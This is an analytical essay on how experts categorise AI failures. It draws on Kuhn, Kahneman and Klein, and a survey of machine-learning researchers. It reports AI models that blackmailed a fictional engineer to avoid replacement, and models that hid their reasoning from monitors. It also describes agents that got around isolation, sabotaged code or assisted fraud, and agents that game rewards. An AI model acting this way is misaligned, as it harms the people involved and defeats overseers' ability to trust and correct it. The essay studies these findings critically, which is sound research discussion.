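The historian of science Thomas Kuhn says in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that even in physics, students learn to sort partly by joining a group. In its 1969 postscript, he writes that students learn a science through exemplars, the solved problems that everyone in the field studies, such as the inclined plane. Students often read a chapter, feel they understand it, and then can't do the problems at the end. They get unstuck when they see a new problem as like one they have met before.

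Students who know Newton's second law, f = ma, still have to learn what counts as the force and the acceleration in each problem, because the equation takes different forms. For an object that has fallen a distance s, it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²). For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²).

Kuhn's best example is a chain of three discoveries:

1. Galileo came to see a pendulum as like his ball on two ramps, which regains its starting height.
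2. Christiaan Huygens wanted to understand a solid body that swings. He imagined it as many tiny pendulums joined together, which then came apart in mid-swing. Each would go its own way, but their common center of gravity would rise only as high as it had started.
3. Daniel Bernoulli saw water running out of a tank as like Huygens's pendulum. If every drop rose as high as its speed allowed, the water's center of gravity would regain the height it had lost.

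Bernoulli could work out from this how fast the water leaves. Water leaves a small hole 5 m below the surface at about 9.9 m/s, the same speed as the block in the slide problem.

Kuhn says that a student acquires a "time-tested and group-licensed way of seeing." "Time-tested" suggests that the student has gained insight. Kuhn argues that very few ways of seeing survive long use, since a group that couldn't tell wolves from dogs might not survive either. But the student may only have adopted a framework that the group licenses. Students pick up the similarities from examples, and Kuhn doubts that anyone can fully answer "Similar with respect to what?" Groups also change how they sort. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and Mars as planets but not the earth, so a student in 1500 who sorted exactly like the experts would have been wrong.

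The second reading seems stronger for AI risk, because its categories have had little time to fail. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization dates only from 2022. Kuhn also thought that developed sciences have relatively few competing schools, which isn't true of AI risk. His account isn't settled for physics either, since many historians and philosophers of science rejected it, as *Thomas Kuhn and Science Education* points out.

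### When to trust an expert's eye

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied people with good judgment, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

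Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet the conditions, and in one large study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Agreement among experts isn't enough for Kahneman and Klein either. They want evidence that it reflects real success, such as fires that do less damage.

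Specification gaming meets the conditions fairly well. Researchers can change a reward, train the agent again, and see whether it still exploits the reward. Someone who has done this many times could become good at spotting rewards that an agent will exploit.

But the feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who had hunches about which patients would get typhoid. He infected them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands, then took their illness as proof that he had been right. AI researchers could be misled in a similar way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) mentions research in which developers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models seem to have learned to hide their intentions. A researcher who saw fewer signs of cheating might wrongly conclude that it had stopped.

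Catastrophe meets neither condition. AI has never caused human extinction, so nobody has had repeated cases from which to learn the warning signs. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of the danger rely heavily on theoretical arguments and personal judgment, with no standard method. So we shouldn't put much trust in anyone's intuition about it, including that of a safety researcher who feels sure of disaster or an engineer who feels sure the idea is nonsense. Kahneman and Klein also warn that skill at one task may not extend to a related one. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. Similarly, a researcher who is good at spotting bad rewards may be no better than anyone else at forecasting extinction.

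These conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reason carefully about things that have never happened. We then have to judge each step of the argument, and researchers can test some of the steps. The blackmail tests, for example, were about whether an AI system will use harmful means to protect itself or its goal.

### One case in three piles

In those tests, models that faced replacement often blackmailed a fictional engineer. People who know the details still put the case in different piles:

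| Reading | Similar case | What to change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behavior | The paperclip maximizer | How developers train the model | The blackmail stops when researchers make the story less dramatic but keep the conflict |
| A product of the scenario's wording | An actor playing a criminal | How researchers design the tests | Models do the same in many plain scenarios with harmless options |
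| A problem of deployment and security | An employee with too much access | What the system can do without approval | Capable agents regularly get around such limits |

The best argument for the first reading is that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's claim that the models had only harmless business instructions and used "deliberate strategic reasoning," knowing that the acts were unethical. Anthropic also reports that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. We might expect the opposite if it had only been playing along with a story.

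This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't control which of these statements the model made, so the runs may have differed in other ways. A model's written reasoning can also be a poor record of what produced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe research in which models changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned it only 20 to 30 percent of the time.

Summerfield and colleagues defend the second reading by comparing these tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe impressed observers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think the blackmail scenario prompted the model in a similar way. By its designers' account, it ruled out other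 ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. So it shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere.

For experiments on conflicting goals, they suggest a harmless comparison in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavers as much as it does when the conflict is about shutting itself down, the story is what makes its behavior seem menacing. They argue that researchers need controls like this to find out whether AI systems can scheme, without ruling it out. However, real offices have pressure and gossip too, and blackmail can harm someone even if a model does it because it seems to fit the story.

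Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before Anthropic published the tests, but their general argument supports the third reading. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one," and want the main defenses to be outside the model. One established defense is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. An assistant that can't send email without approval can't blackmail anyone by email, whatever its reasons. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, applies similar reasoning to the tests and calls the results "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile."

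On this reading, a security engineer doesn't have to know a model's goals, but someone has to set limits, and the limits have to hold. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a way around that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI more responsibility only as it proves reliable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly.

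All three readings can be partly right. The wording may have led the models to pursue a goal, and limits on access would help whether or not it did. But a team still has to divide a limited budget among retraining, better experiments and tighter permissions.

### What 111 experts disagreed about

Field asked people with a background in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of them show how much the answer key could depend on whom we ask:

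| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, so the other columns may not be typical either.

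Field describes two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Each outlook is a set of answers that tended to go together, rather than a separate group of people. For example, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both.

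People who knew the field's terms gave different answers from those who didn't. Among those at least fairly familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. The link was weaker for instrumental convergence. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

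Unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism, as Field suggests, but we would see the same pattern if people who learn a group's vocabulary also pick up its worries. Field asked how well people knew the terms, but not whether the terms helped them predict anything, so the survey can't show whether people who knew the terms understood the risks better or had only adopted the group's framework.

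### Testing a category without a vote

Kuhn's critics accused him of making scientific truth a matter of what a group believes. Kuhn replied that later theories solve more problems and predict more accurately, and that an observer on neither side could see this. We can similarly judge categories of AI failure by whether they help us predict new failures or choose fixes that work.

For example, someone who sorts by setting would expect the boat race and CoinRun to need the same fix because both are games, while someone who sorts by mechanism would expect more varied training to help the CoinRun agent but not the boat. More varied training did help the CoinRun agent. Researchers could test the prediction about the boat by training it on many different courses that still reward hitting targets. It should keep circling wherever that earns more reward than racing.

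A fairer test would use failures that nobody had in mind when they made the categories. Suppose researchers collect 20 of them, each with two possible fixes. People from each camp predict which fix will work better, and engineers then try both. Someone guessing would get about 10 right on average, and 16 or more only about 0.6 percent of the time. If the safety researchers got 16 right, even their critics would have a reason to use their categories. If security engineers got 18 right by asking what each system had access to, their categories would look even better.

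Finding more failures of the same general kind is weaker evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail tests with cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. These cases make it less likely that the blackmail was a quirk of one scenario. But assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers are nearly opposites, and examples of a category broad enough to include both will usually be easy to find, so a useful prediction also has to rule out failures in some situations.

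People would still have to agree on what counts as a fix. A security engineer might call the blackmail problem solved once the model can't send the email, while a safety researcher might want the model to stop trying. They could at least choose a measure before the test, which is easier than agreeing on why models misbehave.

The harder problem is that a category that works for small failures may not work for catastrophic ones, because a much more capable system might fail in ways that none of the 20 cases resemble. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help us find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032 before further measurements settled the question. But no one knows how to take the equivalent measurements for AI, and Narayanan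 and Kapoor doubt that evidence will reconcile the two camps. It can be sensible to take precautions in the meantime because a mistake could do so much harm, but that doesn't show that anyone's categories are right.

Teachers can use the same standard on a small scale. They can describe a real failure, ask students what change would have stopped it, and then reveal what happened when engineers tried to fix it, instead of comparing how a newcomer and a specialist sort the cases. A student who disagreed with the teacher and turned out to be right would get full marks.
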